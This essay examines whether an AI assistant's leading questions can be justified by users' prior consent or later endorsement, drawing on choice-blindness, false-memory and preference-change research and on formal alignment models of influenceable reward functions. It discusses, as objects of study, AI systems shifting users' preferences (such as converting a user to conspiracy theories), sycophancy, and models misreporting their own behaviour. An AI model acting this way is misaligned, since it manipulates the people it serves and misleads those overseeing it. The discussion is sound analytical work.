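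The experiment also measured whether people accepted the plan, which is different from approving of the question's frame, since a participant might accept a plan that followed from a badly framed question. The closest measure of approval was participants' ratings of the two questions, which averaged 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 for usefulness, and 91% agreed that the questions were relevant. But participants gave these ratings before they learned about the flaws and without seeing any other question the assistant could have asked, so the ratings don't amount to later reflective endorsement. They do show that people can think highly of a question and still check the part of the plan it concerned less carefully.

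At the end of the study, the researchers explained each flaw and asked participants whether they had noticed it. People who said yes had still left the flawed paragraph alone 24% of the time. Some of them may have claimed to notice flaws they had missed. But if the figure is roughly right, people often see a problem and say nothing, which is another reason not to treat the lack of an objection to (A) as consent.

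### Defending answers they never gave

A user who answers (A) goes along with a view she hasn't expressed. Researchers in Sweden have studied a more extreme version, called choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their answer for another.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers then had each person read some of the statements aloud and explain the ratings. By then, they had used a slip of paper and glue to reverse the meaning of two of the statements, leaving the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

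Participants objected to 47% of the reversed statements, counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. 69% of participants missed at least one of their two reversals. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations, and all three agreed that 53% of the participants had argued for the opposite of their own view at least once. People with extreme views were more likely to object, but nearly a third of the reversals of the most extreme ratings went unnoticed.

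Participants could easily have objected, since the interviewers repeated each position back as a question, beginning "so you do agree that" or "so you don't agree that", and anyone can claim to have ticked the wrong box. This should discourage an asker who relies on the answerer to say "hey, wait a minute". *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar experiment before a Swedish general election, in which people detected at most 22% of the altered replies to a political survey.

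The interviewers in the park revealed the trick at once, so they couldn't find out whether anyone's views had changed for good. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether changes lasted in two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, reported in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. Participants marked their agreement with 12 political proposals on a tablet, which then moved two of the marks to the other side of the scale. Half of the participants only had to confirm where their marks were, and the other half also had to explain why they held those views. Everyone rated the same proposals again a few minutes later and about a week later.

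Participants accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. After a week, 41% of these answers in the first experiment and 47% in the second were still on the wrong side of the scale. For answers the tablet had not altered, the shares were 12% and 17%.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of the trick, because participants tended to accept alterations on matters where they were less confident, and those views might have drifted anyway. A fairer comparison includes every altered answer, corrected or not, because the tablet altered answers at random. On a 100-point scale, altering an answer moved the next rating by about 13 points in the first experiment and 12 in the second. After a week, the shifts were about 5 and 7 points. That is a modest effect, though it came from a single exchange lasting a few minutes.

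Strandberg and colleagues put more weight on the finding that, among people who accepted an altered answer, those who also had to explain it moved about 10 points further. This may not be strong evidence against questions such as (A), which get the answerer talking on the basis of a view she hasn't expressed. People who had to explain their answers also corrected the alterations more often (53% against 44% in the first experiment), so those who still accepted them may have had weaker views to begin with. Across all the altered answers, having to explain made no significant difference in either experiment. Among people who accepted an altered answer, those who explained themselves for longer did not shift further.

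The comparison with (A) is imperfect in other ways too. The tablet displayed an answer as one the participant had already given, whereas (A) only assumes one. Participants also had to give reasons *for* the view, but a user who answers "the mortgage" is giving a reason not to leave, or at least not yet, and she may talk herself into staying.

An assistant could come much closer to the Swedish experiments by misreporting what the user has said. Suppose it tells her in April, "In March you said you wanted to leave. What has changed since then?" In March she said only that she had been thinking about it. If she accepts the summary, she is in the same position as someone reading an altered survey. She could catch the error by checking her original message, but most people have no reason to check a summary that sounds right.

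Her memory of what she wanted might also be unreliable. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, researchers altered people's answers to a questionnaire and later gave them a memory test. When people didn't notice an alteration, 68% of their answers on the memory test shifted toward the alteration. Only 19% of their other answers changed at all. A user who looks back on (A) may sincerely remember wanting to leave before the assistant asked, and so judge the question fair.

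The effect may not extend to every kind of decision. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the political experiment in Argentina and found no change in how people intended to vote. Participants were also less confident in the altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the change. If this holds for conversations about work, an assistant could ask the user how sure she is that she wants to leave, and treat a hesitant answer as a reason to stop assuming that she does.

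### Whether choosing changes what people like

Psychologists have been testing for much longer whether people come to prefer what they choose. This matters for the consent request because a user who chooses (A) over another question might then think better of (A) just because she chose it.

In the classic experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, a participant ranks 15 items, chooses between two she ranked close together, such as the seventh and the ninth, and then ranks all 15 again. On average, the chosen item rises in the second ranking and the rejected item falls. Psychologists took this widening gap, called spreading, as evidence that choosing changes preferences. The usual explanation is that people feel uneasy about the good points of what they turned down and ease the discomfort by deciding it wasn't so good after all.

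Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that the gap can widen even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose 100 people rank a lamp seventh and a clock ninth. For 75 of them, this ranking is accurate. The other 25 prefer the clock and would normally rank it seventh and the lamp ninth, but they were careless. Everyone then chooses the item they prefer and ranks the items again, this time accurately.

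The 75 who choose the lamp don't change their rankings. For the 25 who choose the clock, the chosen item rises two places and the rejected item falls two, which counts as four places of spreading. The average over all 100 people is (25 × 4) / 100 = 1 place, so researchers would report that choosing changes preferences, even though the choice only revealed what 25 people had thought all along.

It doesn't help to leave out those 25 people and compare the rest with a control group that never chose, because the control group still contains careless people who will correct themselves. Chen and Risen also had some participants complete both rankings before choosing. The gap still widened, even though the choice came too late to have caused the change.

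Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, argue that Chen and Risen's theorem is incorrect as stated but holds in a more limited form. According to *When Flexibility Is Stable*, Sagarin and Skowronski showed that the problem shrinks as people's choices become more random. But the lamp and clock example doesn't depend on the theorem, and it alone shows that the classic design can mislead. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, complained that researchers kept publishing studies with the classic design without addressing the criticism.

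Better designs use choices that can't reveal what a person already wanted. Sharot and colleagues led people to believe they were choosing between holiday destinations when the choice was not theirs. People still raised their opinion of the destination they thought they had picked. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that avoided the flaw in earlier designs, with 2,191 participants. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no evidence that unpublished null results explained it.

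However, the effect may be limited to certain kinds of choice. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, offered people lotteries with real prizes. Each person first chose between a target lottery and one that was obviously better or obviously worse, so the researchers could decide in advance who would take the target. Each person then chose between the target and a new lottery, neither of which was clearly better. If choosing something makes people like it more, those who had taken the target at first should have chosen it more often in the second choice than those who had rejected it. They didn't, although the experiment was large enough to detect an effect that mattered for economics.

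A lottery has exact odds and prizes, so people can judge it without consulting their past behaviour. Feelings about a job are vaguer, more like feelings about a holiday destination. Alós-Ferrer and Granic also say they didn't test whether choices with real trade-offs change preferences, and leaving a job involves many trade-offs. So it is reasonable to expect some effect on a user who has chosen between answers or between questions, but there is little basis for estimating its size.

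This makes it harder to use prior consent and later endorsement together. Suppose the user chooses (A) from a list and says a month later that it was the right question. If choosing (A) made her like it more, her consent helped to produce her endorsement, so the endorsement adds less support for (A) than it seems to.

Chen and Risen's objection applies here as well. Suppose users who agreed to (A) are later happier with it than users who heard it without being asked for consent. This wouldn't show that asking for consent makes people feel respected, because the users who agreed probably include more people who already wanted to leave and would have liked (A) anyway. To test the effect of asking, a developer would have to decide at random who gets a consent request, then compare everyone who got one, including those who refused (A), with everyone who didn't.

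### False memories from leading questions

Research on eyewitnesses comes closer to (A), because it tests questions with false presuppositions. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories (2024)* reports an experiment in which 200 people watched a video of a robbery and some of them then answered questions about it, several of which were misleading. One exchange with a chatbot, for example, falsely presupposed that the robbers had arrived by car.

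People who answered misleading questions from a generative chatbot, which composed its own replies, formed nearly three times as many false memories as a control group and about 1.7 times as many as people who read misleading questions in a written survey. A week later, 36.8% of the responses in the generative chatbot group still reflected the false information. A chatbot that followed a script produced fewer false memories than the generative one.

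The written survey shows that a misleading question can do harm even without a conversation. The generative chatbot also told people that their answer was correct when they accepted a false presupposition, and earlier research had found that such confirmation strengthens false memories. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the chatbot's extra influence came from its questions and how much from its replies.

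An assistant can easily confirm an assumption without meaning to. If the user answers (A) with "the mortgage" and the assistant says "That makes sense, a mortgage keeps a lot of people in jobs they want to leave", it has repeated the assumption and approved of her answer. A more cautious reply would be "Apart from the mortgage, would you want to go?", which lets her say that she wouldn't.

A follow-up in 2025, *Slip Through the Chat*, tested 180 people who had read an article. Some then read a summary that contained false information, while others discussed the article with a chatbot that included false information in its replies. Both produced false memories, and the chatbot produced more. This supports the idea that conversation makes people easier to mislead, but it is weaker evidence about questions, because the chatbot could state the falsehoods directly.

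In both experiments, the researchers could check the facts. A video shows whether there was a car, but nothing comparable shows whether the user wanted to leave her job in March. She could be easier to mislead than the participants, since she has no clear memory that contradicts the question, or harder, since she knows far more about her own life than they knew about a short video. We can't tell from the experiments which is more likely, but they suggest that a user's recollection of what she wanted is weak evidence about (A), unless she can support it with something she wrote before the assistant asked.

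### A warning before or an explanation after

If answering a question can change a person's views, disclosure might prevent the change. A supporter of prior consent would want the disclosure before the person answers, while a supporter of later endorsement could allow it afterwards. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested disclosure at both points, although they studied writing suggestions, not questions.

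In two experiments with 2,582 participants, people wrote about social issues using an AI tool that suggested how to continue their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, people's attitudes had moved towards that side, and most hadn't realised that the suggestions were biased. The shift was not reliably smaller among participants who were warned about the bias before they started or told about it after they finished writing.

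This weakens the case for general consent, in which a user agrees to questions that may contain hidden assumptions, because a user who knows that an assistant may be biased can still fail to spot the bias in a particular sentence. It is less of a problem for the full consent request, which states exactly what (A) assumes and offers the user another question. The people in the experiments got a warning but no unbiased suggestions to switch to.

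The failure of the later explanation matters more for endorsement. An assistant might hope to correct the influence of (A) by telling the user what it had assumed and then asking whether she minds. If the explanation doesn't change her new attitude, she will judge the question with that attitude. But Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked people what they thought about the social issues, not whether they approved of the suggestions, so a participant could have kept her new opinion and still objected strongly to how she had acquired it.

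No published experiment seems to have varied the frame of an AI system's question and measured both whether people consented to it beforehand and whether they endorsed it later. In a simple design, researchers could randomly assign equal numbers of users to question A, question B ("What would make it worth staying?") or question C ("What are you weighing?"). They could ask a random half of each group for consent before asking the question. A month later, they could show everyone all three questions and ask which would have been best to start with.

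The answers would measure how much answering a question leads people to approve of its frame. Suppose answering a question doesn't affect which question people prefer, and 60% of users prefer (C), 30% prefer (A) and 10% prefer (B). Then 60% of those who got (C) would pick the question they had answered, along with 30% of those who got (A) and 10% of those who got (B). The average across the three groups is about 33%. It would be a third however popular each question was, because the shares add up to 100%. If 50% of users picked their own question, the extra 17 points would come from having answered it.

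Those extra points wouldn't all be adaptive endorsement, because some users might have learned from answering that their question was a good one. Researchers could try to tell the two apart by checking whether users' reasons mention anything that happened before the conversation, and whether the gap shrinks once everyone has spent ten minutes answering the other two questions.

### Milgram's grateful participants

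The most famous evidence that people later approve of what researchers did to them comes from Milgram's experiments with fake electric shocks in the early 1960s. Many participants became visibly distressed. Milgram later sent them a report on the research and a questionnaire asking how they now felt about having taken part. Of those who replied, 84% said they were glad or very glad to have taken part, about 15% were neutral, and 1.3% disapproved.

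The result gives defenders of later endorsement strong support, because the participants had been through the experience, knew about the deception, and had had time to think about it. They were also free to complain, at least in principle.

Haslam and colleagues (2015) looked at participants' responses in the Milgram archive at Yale. They argue that the main thing to explain is how happy people were to have taken part, and they attribute this to Milgram's success in convincing participants that they had contributed to valuable science. On this account, participants were judging the experience under a description that Milgram had supplied, rather than simply deciding that the benefits outweighed the distress.

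Milgram's description of the experiment may have been accurate. The research became important, and learning this gives a participant a good reason to feel better about an unpleasant experience. But Milgram wanted his participants to approve, and he wrote the account they had in mind when they judged the experiment. Nobody sent a random half of them a report that emphasized the deception and distress, so we can't tell from the archive how much his explanation affected their judgment. They were also judging the experiment as a whole, and could be glad they took part while still minding how the experimenter treated them.

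Even so, the case suggests that an assistant should be careful how it asks the user to judge (A). It could say, "In March I asked you a question that has helped a lot of people face up to a difficult decision. Was it useful?" Or it could say, "In March I assumed you wanted to leave, which you hadn't said. Was that fair?" Both descriptions might be true, and the user might well approve after hearing the first and object after the second.

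## Whose verdict counts when the two tests disagree

Suppose the assistant asks the user, as fairly as it can, whether she consents to being asked (A), "What is stopping you from leaving?" Months later, without seeking praise, it asks for her verdict on the question. Both of her answers are honest, but they may conflict.

| | She later endorses (A) | She later rejects (A) |
|---|---|---|
| She agreed to (A) | "I said yes, and it was the right question." | "I said yes, but it stopped me thinking about what I liked." |
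| She refused (A) | "I said no, but somebody needed to ask me that." | "I said no, and I was right." |

A user who agreed to (A) and later rejects it may only be unhappy that she resigned, and not object to the frame itself. She may also have discovered something the assistant should have disclosed, in which case her consent was faulty from the start. But sometimes she understood (A), agreed to it, and now thinks it was a poor way to put the matter, which involves no contradiction.

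If a user refuses (A), the assistant wrongs her by asking it anyway, even if she later endorses the question, just as the surgeon wronged Sun's patient who came to love his new nose. But she might instead refuse (A), hear the same question from her sister, and be grateful for it. Her gratitude suggests that (A) was a good question, but the assistant was still right to respect her refusal.

Some of the conflict disappears if prior consent determines whether the assistant may ask a question and later endorsement determines whether the frame was good. But to choose its next question, the assistant still needs to know how much each verdict should count.

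### The earlier verdict or the later one

The simplest rule is to let the earlier self decide. She gave her verdict before (A) could influence her, and the assistant can find out her verdict before it asks the question.

A user might even try to bind her later self by saying, "Keep asking what's stopping me, even if I tell you to drop it." According to Chwang, Gerald Dworkin suggests that a person can rule out her later dissent by explicitly saying so when she consents. That makes sense for a user who knows that she dodges the subject, but Chwang doubts that it holds generally. Suppose someone asks, while fully rational, to be euthanised if she ever becomes mildly senile, and when she does, she no longer wants to die. It is hard to believe that her earlier request settles the matter.

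If Parfit (1973) is right in *Later selves and moral principles*, the earlier verdict also loses authority with time. On his view, being the same person over time consists in psychological and physical continuity, which comes in degrees, and past commitments bind less when the psychological connections are weak. An instruction the user gave last week would then count for more than one she gave ten years ago, when she was single and new to her career.

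The later self knows what it was like to answer (A), which is a reason to let her decide. But the question may have changed what she values. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, imagines a government that nudges someone to adopt a child although he prefers to stay child-free. He bonds with the child and is sincerely glad of the nudge, so it passes any test that consults him only afterwards. Pettigrew thinks the nudge was still illegitimate, because the government steered him towards something he didn't want, knowing that this would make him want it.

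The philosopher Elizabeth Harman calls the corresponding way of making one's own decisions "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. It seems sensible for someone on a sofa deciding whether to go for a run, but Pettigrew adapts one of Harman's examples to show how it can fail. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will love that particular child and wouldn't exchange it for any other, so she will be glad she didn't wait, but that is a terrible reason not to wait.

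The runner presumably valued being fit before she left the sofa, while Deborah's gladness would come from an attachment that her decision created. Later approval of (A) could be either kind.

### The user who keeps changing her mind

A later verdict may not be the last one. Suppose the user endorses (A) in April, regrets it in June and endorses it again in December. Kasachkoff raised this objection to subsequent consent, asking whether there is any limit to how often a person's change of mind can alter our judgment of what someone did to her.

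Chwang replies that people also change their minds beforehand. A user could agree to (A), refuse it and agree again, all before the assistant has asked it. One might answer that only her last word before the question counts. Chwang gives three reasons to reject this:

- There may be no last word. A very fast person could say yes one second before the act, no half a second before, yes a quarter of a second before, and so on without end.
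- An earlier word may deserve more weight, as when someone refuses while sober and agrees the next day while drunk.
- A defender of subsequent consent could adopt the mirror image of the rule and count the first word after the act.

The endless series is only a technicality, since a real user sends a last message. The drunk example is convincing. The mirror image works less well for questions, because a user who has just answered (A) has had no time to reflect on it. Her first judgment of how good the question was is probably her least considered one, while she may well have given the most thought to whether to allow the question by the time she made her last judgment before it was asked.

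The philosopher Joel Feinberg would follow the decision the person made when she was acting most voluntarily. If two decisions were equally voluntary, perhaps the earlier one should prevail. This rule works well for the drunk person, and for a user who condemns (A) on the day her new employer makes her redundant. Chwang tests it with a creature that spends nearly its whole life confused, happily wearing a red hat. In its only five lucid minutes, it decides that the hat is demeaning and orders that nobody let it wear the hat again. Feinberg's rule seems to let that decision govern the rest of the creature's life, and Chwang isn't sure that it should.

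The rule is also hard to apply to questions, because the user is certain to be free of (A)'s influence only before she hears it, but knows what answering it is like only afterwards. Neither moment is better in every way, so asking when she was at her best doesn't settle which verdict should count. Feinberg's idea is more useful for discarding bad verdicts, such as those she gave while drunk, hurried or furious, than for choosing between two good ones.

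### Weighing the selves together

The assistant could count every self's verdict instead of picking one self. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew argues that someone facing a decision that may change her values should treat herself as a collective of selves who value different things. Each self assigns a value to the possible outcomes, and the person takes a weighted average of those values. A University of Bristol summary of the book compares this to combining climate scientists' judgments on future sea level.

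This avoids ignoring anybody, but someone has to set the weights, and much of the book is about how. Giving every day of the user's life equal weight would heavily favour (A) if it changed her for good, because most of the days affected would come after the change. An asker could then outweigh her present judgment by creating enough future days on which she approved.

Weighted averages are also more natural when people decide for themselves. A woman deciding whether to emigrate can reasonably consider the person she would become. When an assistant does this on a user's behalf, it is considering the views of someone it would help to create and can't yet ask.

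### A decision process in which preferences change

Computer scientists have described the problem mathematically. In a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions, each action an AI system takes affects what happens next and earns a reward. The system tries to get the highest expected total reward. In the standard model, one fixed reward function scores every action.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person whose reward function can change. The variable *θ* represents everything in her mind that affects how she evaluates the system's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of *θ* has its own reward function. An action can change *θ* as well as the outside world, so the system can influence the standard by which she judges it.

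In the job example, the actions are questions, the outside world includes the user's job, and *θ* includes how much she wants to leave. Because each *θ* may score the same question differently, the designer has to decide which scores count. Two of the options that Carroll and colleagues examine correspond to letting the earlier or the later self decide:

- The initial-reward objective scores every step by the *θ* the person had at the start.
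- The final-reward objective scores every step by the *θ* she has at the end.

An assistant that counts only a person's initial preferences can still have reason to influence that person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, so by his initial preferences the assistant should get him to become one. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because only the original Derek's preferences count. Initial preferences can also trap people. A therapy chatbot that serves the preferences of a man who starts out endorsing his unhealthy patterns of thought will encourage those patterns, even if he would later have come to question them.

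Counting only final preferences gives the assistant even more freedom to influence people. In another example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob strongly opposes this, but exposure would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who strongly approves of it. A system that maximises how well the outcome satisfies his final preferences will convert him, even if it has only one step to act.

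Carroll and colleagues also propose a more cautious requirement, which they call unambiguous desirability. A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, must do at least as well as inaction by the standards of every *θ* the person could reach:

EU(policy, *θ*) ≥ EU(inaction, *θ*) for every *θ*

Here EU is the expected total reward. Inaction always meets the requirement, so Carroll and colleagues add that the system should pick an acceptable policy that no other acceptable policy improves on by one *θ* without doing worse by another.

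In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that this would probably recommend inaction in many realistic situations. They prefer to let the system pursue an estimate of the person's well-being within several limits. One limit, the reflective endorsement constraint, requires her dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, judged by the preferences she has at the end, to stay below a set tolerance. Her dissatisfaction is high if she would have preferred some readily available change.

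This closely resembles later reflective endorsement and has the same problem with a user who changes her mind. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the result depends on when the period ends. The user who regrets (A) only in June would pass the test in April and at Christmas. They say a designer could instead require endorsement over a longer period, but they leave open how to measure dissatisfaction and how much to tolerate.

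### Scoring the questions

A hypothetical example shows how these proposals differ. Suppose the assistant can ask one question or stay silent, and silence scores 0 under any set of preferences. In one conversation, it can ask the leading question (A) or the open question (C), "What are you weighing?" In another, it can ask (C) or the helpful reframing (D), "Are you tired of the work, or tired of being the person everyone relies on?"

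| Option | Score by her initial preferences | Score by the preferences that (A) or (D) would give her |
|---|---|---|
| Leading question (A) | −2 | +6 |
| Helpful reframing (D) | −2 | +6 |
| Open question (C) | +1 | +1 |
| Silence | 0 | 0 |

At first, the user finds (A) presumptuous and (D) intrusive. But asking her either one would change her preferences, and by her new preferences it would have been an excellent question. Asking (C) or staying silent would not change her preferences.

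| The assistant's rule | When it could ask (A) | When it could ask (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the score by initial preferences | Asks (C) | Asks (C) |
| Maximise the score by final preferences | Asks (A) | Asks (D) |
| Do at least as well as silence by all preferences | Asks (C) | Asks (C) |
| Meet the reflective endorsement constraint | May ask (A) or (C) | May ask (D) or (C) |

Both (A) and (D) meet the reflective endorsement constraint because each would give the user preferences by which no other option would have been better. Silence would leave her with her initial preferences, and by those she would rather have heard (C). Her dissatisfaction would be 1, so silence fails the constraint if the tolerance is below 1.

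If a weighted average gives the changed preferences a share *w* of the weight, (A) scores −2(1 − *w*) + 6*w* = 8*w* − 2. It beats silence when *w* is above 0.25 and beats (C) when *w* is above 0.375. The same is true of (D). These calculations assume that a point means the same to both selves. An earlier self could therefore block (A) by exaggerating her dislike of it, and a later self could exaggerate in return. Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest would never settle.

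(A) and (D) have the same scores, so every rule treats them alike, as would any other rule that uses only these scores. An assistant that follows initial preferences asks neither the leading question nor the helpful one, while an assistant that follows final preferences asks both.

Carroll and colleagues make the same point by comparing Bob with Diana, who is slumped on the couch scrolling through her phone. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want it to, but once energised she will want nudges, including when she is tired. Diana's scores are identical to Bob's, yet nudging her seems much more acceptable than turning him into a conspiracy theorist. If we accept both intuitions, no general formula that uses only the scores can get both cases right.

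One could object that the scores must have left something out. Carroll and colleagues partly agree, but doubt that designers could capture everything relevant in the scores. For (A) and (D), some of the missing information is easy to name. (A) assumes the user wants to leave, which she never said, whereas (D) offers a distinction she can check against her own working week. Another of Kanwal and Tran's limits could help, because it forbids a system to increase a person's factual errors about things that shape her preferences. If (A) leaves the user falsely believing she had wanted to leave all along, it breaks this limit even if she approves. They also limit how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. This limit could rule out nine conversations that each push her slightly, but it wouldn't separate (A) from (D) if both moved her equally far.

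The requirement to do at least as well as silence also has a loophole. It applies to the total score, so harmless questions can offset a leading one. Suppose the assistant asks two open questions and one leading question, and their scores add up. The total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 by the user's initial preferences and 1 + 1 + 6 = 8 by the changed ones, which is no worse than silence in either case. To close the loophole, the assistant would have to apply the requirement to each question separately.

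Silence is also an odd baseline for a conversation, since a user who says she has been thinking about leaving her job expects a reply. Comparing each question with (C) would be more demanding and more natural. Kanwal and Tran suggest something similar for their limit on influence, where the baseline for an educational system might be a human tutor.

### Three ways to combine the tests

Since neither test seems sufficient alone, an assistant might combine them. It could accept a frame that passes either test, require it to pass both, or ask only with consent and stop if the user later rejects the frame.

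| Her two verdicts on (A) | Either is enough | Both are required | Consent opens, rejection revokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed, later endorsed | Justified | Justified | Justified, and may continue |
| Agreed, later rejected | Justified | Not justified | Justified at the time, but must stop |
| Refused, later endorsed | Justified | Not justified | Not justified, but she may now invite it |
| Refused, later rejected | Not justified | Not justified | Not justified |

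Requiring a question to pass only one of the two tests is far too generous to the asker. An assistant could then ignore a clear refusal because it expected the person to approve later, or ignore every later complaint because the person had consented beforehand.

Requiring both approvals lets either the earlier or the later self veto the question. Pettigrew considers a version of this for nudges, in which the government asks whether the person would approve both before and after the nudge. This test correctly rules out nudging the man who prefers to stay child-free, but Pettigrew concludes that it fails as a general test. An assistant also has a practical problem, because it never has the second verdict when it asks the question. If the user agrees to (A) in March and rejects it in June, the rule implies that the assistant was never justified in asking, even though it did everything she could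 have wanted at the time.

Letting consent open the question and rejection close it leads to much the same behaviour without that odd result. Suppose users agree to 80% of good frames and 20% of bad ones, and would later endorse 80% of the good frames and 40% of the bad ones. (The numbers are invented.) If the two verdicts are independent:

| | Good frames | Bad frames |
|---|---|---|
| Pass at least one test | 96% | 52% |
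| Pass the consent test, so the assistant asks once | 80% | 20% |
| Pass both tests, so the assistant may continue | 64% | 8% |

An assistant that requires both verdicts, but doesn't try to predict the second, asks and later drops the same questions as one that treats consent as revocable. They differ in how they judge the 12% of bad frames that users accept and later reject. It seems fairer to say that the assistant was justified in trying these frames but would be wrong to continue using them.

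Users should be able to withdraw their consent easily. Chwang describes someone who agrees to sell his Beatles albums for $50 and changes his mind the next day. Chwang thinks this change of mind deserves less protection than a change of mind about sex. The buyer may have been counting on the albums, but an assistant loses nothing if a user withdraws permission for (A).

This rule also makes Kasachkoff's problem less pressing, because the assistant needs to know only whether the user is willing to hear (A) now. It doesn't need a final verdict on what it asked in March, so the user can withdraw permission in June and give it again at Christmas.

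Revocation gives the least protection to the people a question has changed most. In the calculation, 20 of every 100 frames that users accepted are bad, and the second test removes 12 of those 20. It might remove none if the influence that led users to accept the bad frames also led them to endorse them later. The assistant therefore still has to check whether a user's later approval is an adaptive endorsement.

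Users also miss some good questions under the rule, since the assistant never asks the 20% of well-framed questions that they refuse. It could raise a refused question again when something relevant has changed, though asking for permission every week would wear down the refusal. If the user's sister asks her (A) over dinner and it helps, the user can tell the assistant that she would like to talk about it after all.

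## Which test an AI system could check

Suppose an assistant asks (A), "What is stopping you from leaving?", only if the user consents, and stops asking it if she later rejects the question. The assistant learns within seconds whether she consents, because she types her answer, but it may never learn what she thinks of the question months later.

| | What the assistant can record | What it can only infer |
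|---|---|---|
| Prior consent | The request, the alternatives it offered and her reply | Whether she understood the request, and whether she would have agreed to another wording |
| Later endorsement | The follow-up message, and her reply if she sends one | What silent users think, whether approval is adaptive, and how she would have judged a question she never got |

Consent looks much easier to check, but a recorded "yes" shows consent to a question's frame only if the request disclosed that frame. Suppose the assistant writes "I'd like to ask about some practical matters. Is that all right?" and, when she agrees, asks (A). She has clearly said yes, but the assistant never told her that (A) presupposes she wants to leave. The consent test therefore depends on whether an AI system can state what its own questions presuppose.

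### Whether a model can state its own frame

Part of a frame is visible in the wording. The assistant can compare (A) with the user's message and notice the assumptions in (A) without any special knowledge of itself. A second model or a human reviewer could do this just as well.

The words don't show why the assistant chose (A) over (C), "What are you weighing?" Perhaps it guessed that she had made up her mind and wanted encouragement. She might care more about that guess than about the presupposition, because the guess would also influence the assistant's later replies.

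Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) studied guesses of this kind in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*. They prompted language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, to list their most likely assumptions about the writer of a message and give each a probability. One message came from someone who felt left out because a friend hadn't invited her to a wedding. Llama's top assumption, with a probability of 0.5, was that she was hurt and seeking validation.

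Human annotators partly agreed with the lists. For each of 90 messages, they chose the best of the assumptions that a model had ranked first, fifth and tenth. They chose the top-ranked one more than 40% of the time for every model, against 33% by chance, though the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini. The models also scored messages on nine fixed scales, such as how much the writer wants validation. On a measure of agreement with the annotators where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the largest models reached about 0.72. (Newer models may do better.)

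An assumption can be plausible without having influenced the model's reply. To test for influence, Cheng and colleagues trained probes, which are simple detectors of patterns in a model's internal activity, to predict the stated assumptions. They then strengthened or weakened those patterns while the model was writing. Strengthening patterns such as the one for seeking emotional support generally made the replies more validating, so the stated assumptions correspond to something that affects behaviour. But changing the patterns had only a small effect on whether the model accepted a doubtful premise in the user's message, which is the behaviour closest to framing.

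A probe on Llama's activity could also predict Gemini's assumptions about the same message. This suggests that Llama's activity contains an interpretation of the user that other models share, but it doesn't show that Llama has privileged access to its own reasons.

Stating assumptions can also change what the model does next. Cheng and colleagues found that models could become more sycophantic after scoring the user on the fixed scales. An assistant that first writes "she wants encouragement" might therefore be more likely to ask (A). It could write the question first and explain it afterwards, but then the explanation might be a rationalisation.

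Disclosing a wrong assumption can still help, because the user can correct it. Cheng and colleagues asked people about messages that sought reassurance indirectly. When the message was addressed to another person, people said in 94% of answers that the writer mainly wanted comfort or reassurance. When they imagined sending it to an AI system, they said in only 58% of answers that they would mainly expect comfort or reassurance. The models nevertheless gave such messages high scores for validation-seeking. A user who reads "I'm assuming you'd like some encouragement" can reply that she wanted a straight answer.

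General assurances deserve less trust. Suppose she tells the assistant to be blunt but not to assume she wants to quit, and it replies that it never makes such assumptions. That is a prediction about questions it hasn't written yet. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well models predict their own behaviour in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured 12 models on nine evaluations, including how often a model abandons a correct answer when someone disagrees, and asked each model to predict its own rates in different situations.

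| What the prediction was based on | Correlation with the model's measured behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its own prediction, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its own prediction, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| Its prediction for "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the items | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the items | 0.35 |

The models seem to have been describing AI assistants in general. Working from descriptions alone, they also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Frontier models did not predict their own behaviour detectably better than smaller models did, although the data can't rule out a small improvement. Training models on records of their own behaviour improved their predictions in narrow cases, but it also changed the behaviour they were supposed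 to predict.

An assistant's account of how often it asks leading questions is probably no more reliable than the self-predictions Blandfort and Pawar tested, though they didn't study leading questions. A developer would do better to sample real conversations and count the questions that presuppose something the user hadn't said. A separate model could do the counting. In their study, an outside model given a record of another model's past behaviour predicted the rest of that behaviour better than the other model did from the same record (0.28 against 0.19).

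A separate model could also check each consent request against the question it introduces. If the request omitted the question's assumption that the user wants to leave, the assistant could add it before showing her the request or the question. Consent to the wording of (A) would then be fairly easy to check, though the assistant's reasons for choosing (A) would remain uncertain.

### What a follow-up can establish

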